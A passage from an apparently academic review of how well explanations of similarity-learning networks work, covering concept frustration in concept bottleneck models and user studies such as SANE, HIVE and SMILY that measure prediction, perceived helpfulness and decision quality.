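where Z_rl is the similarity between the named directions and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the unnamed one. For the traveller, Z_rl is negative. Depth is negatively related to both distances, so the product on the right is positive. Frustration isn't a logical contradiction, since three properties can have correlations of −0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 with each other. It suggests that the named concepts don't relate to each other as simply as the list implies.

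The similarities in this test give more weight than ordinary cosines do to directions that affect the label. The weights are computed using the gradient of a small classifier near its decision boundary.

Parisini and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which first predict the named concepts and then predict the label from those alone. On 600 artificial datasets, frustration made the models worse at predicting both the label and the named concepts, and it distorted the relations among the predicted concepts. Leaving out a concept can therefore make the remaining coordinates less accurate.

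They also tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcastic headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with the intensity of the sentiment left out. The other was to tell gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern left out. Adding the missing concept reduced frustration in both tasks (p = 0.0488 for each), but this is weak evidence because the ten cross-validation rounds behind each result share most of their training data.

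The measure showed no significant difference in either task when it used ordinary cosines between directions. Similarity scores usually rely on ordinary geometry, so comparing concept directions by their cosines may not reveal that a similarity explanation lacks a concept. These experiments didn't involve readers, so they don't show whether adding the concept helped anyone understand the model.

### Finding an explanation helpful

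User studies measure whether people like an explanation, can predict what the network will do, and make better decisions. The SANE study by Plummer and colleagues shows why liking and prediction need to be measured separately. In it, 59 people saw an image A and two others, B and C, and guessed which one the similarity network had scored as the better match for A. Different groups saw different explanations, and participants also said whether the explanations had helped. The table gives five of the seven versions.

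| Shown with the images | Fashion, correct | Fashion, found it helpful | Animals, correct | Animals, found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random maps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Saliency maps | 56.7% | 100% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| SANE attributes | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Saliency maps and SANE attributes | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

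Everyone who saw saliency maps for fashion found them helpful, yet this group guessed less accurately than the group given no explanation. Maps and attributes together gave the highest accuracy on fashion, though only 55.6% of people found them helpful. Each version was tested on only about eight people on average. On animals, even people shown random maps were 8 points more accurate than those given no explanation, so differences of that size may well be chance. The 19-point gain from SANE attributes on animals is more promising.

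Other ratings are similarly hard to interpret. On a questionnaire about explanation quality in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), the highest-scoring group averaged 0.78, and a group that received no concept explanations averaged 0.74. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well they understood an explanation method. The average was 3.8 after they had done a task with the method and fell to 3.5 after they learned how well they had done.

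### Seeing the same likeness as the network

HIVE reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the studies of prototype networks, participants rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the image the network had matched it with. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, these ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, there was no significant relationship either.

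*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable and that HIVE hid the prototypes' activation values from participants. Unreliable ratings would weaken any correlation, so the correlation of 0.06 may exaggerate the gap. But Hoffmann and colleagues found mismatches between visual likeness and ProtoPNet's scores without using ratings, so the gap is probably real. In *ProDG* (2026), people chose which of two prototype explanations better matched an image, and did better than chance on ImageNet. One of the two explanations came from randomly selected classes, which may have made the choice easy.

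People can also disagree with a network because they aren't paying attention. Participants in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) correctly picked the odd image out of three 85.6% of the time, while embedding similarities were right over 97% of the time. The paper notes that crowd workers often try to finish surveys as fast as possible. *Aligned Machine* (2026) evaluated embedding models by having 115 people judge which of two pairs was more alike. Such a comparison can show that a network's similarities are close to human ones, but not that anyone understands an explanation of them.

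Several recent studies test the concepts themselves. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to describe concepts in one or two words and measured how similar their descriptions were. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people named concepts and looked for an image that didn't belong. These tasks test whether a concept looks coherent, but people can agree on a wrong name. If every example of the leaky coordinate above shows stripes, everyone will call it "stripes" without knowing about the wall.

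### Predicting the network's score

A claim that people understand a similarity explanation needs evidence that they can predict the network's behaviour. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, tested this for sentences. Their feature attributions approximate the network's distance between two sentences by

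(x − y)ᵀ A (x − y),

where x and y record which words each sentence contains, and A gives weights to words and pairs of words. Their analogies are other pairs of sentences with a similar relationship and a similar distance. For "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard", which the network put 0.38 apart, one analogy paired a man playing a keyboard with a guy playing hackysack, at 0.40.

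In the study, 41 people used explanations to judge whether the network considered two sentences similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. The survey had 30 questions about ten pairs and covered five explanation methods. Analogies and the full feature attributions both led to significantly more correct answers than the other three methods, but didn't differ significantly from each other. Some participants preferred the analogies because they gave more information, while others found the important words shorter and more precise.

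However, participants who saw feature attributions also saw the explanation's estimate of the distance, and those who saw analogies saw the network's distances for the analogous pairs. They could have done well by repeating these numbers without understanding the reasons. Ramamurthy and colleagues give further evidence that people used their own judgement with the analogies, but the study had no group without explanations.

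*VisionLogic* (2025) avoids this problem for class labels. Participants see explanations and the model's decisions for sets of 5, 10 and 15 images, then predict its decisions for seven new images without explanations, so to succeed they have to learn something that applies to new images. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) also measures prediction separately, with 24 people predicting the model's output and 42 rating concepts or finding examples that don't belong.

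### Making better decisions

Researchers need to test separately whether an explanation improves people's decisions, even if it helps them predict the network. People who learn that a network's similarity scores depend on something irrelevant to their work can predict those scores well without making better decisions. Trusting an accurate network can also improve people's decisions even if they don't understand it.

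In one HIVE test, people judged whether a bird classifier's prediction was correct, using only its explanation. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In another test, people saw four predictions, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations contained useful information, but not enough for people to catch errors reliably.

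In the SMILY study, 12 pathologists each assessed three prostate images with the new tool and three with an ordinary list of similar images. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and the tool as more capable (6 against 4.7), and all 12 preferred it. Their diagnostic accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the two. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement, and Cai, Reif and colleagues say that detecting one would take a full clinical trial. Besides adjusting concept sliders, SMILY users could select a region or mark good examples, so the results don't show how much the sliders contributed. Some pathologists used the tools to investigate how the search worked, which suggests that people may learn more from changing a concept and seeing what happens than from reading its name.

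Roberts and colleagues leave user studies of their similarity explanations to future work, so it is unknown whether people correctly read the ranked list for the striped shirt and blouse. A suitable study would show one group pairs of garments with their scores and concept lists, and another group the same pairs with only the scores. Both groups would then predict, without any lists, which of two new pairs the network scores higher. The most informative cases would be those where a shopper would not expect the network's score, such as two dissimilar garments that score high because of the studio wall.
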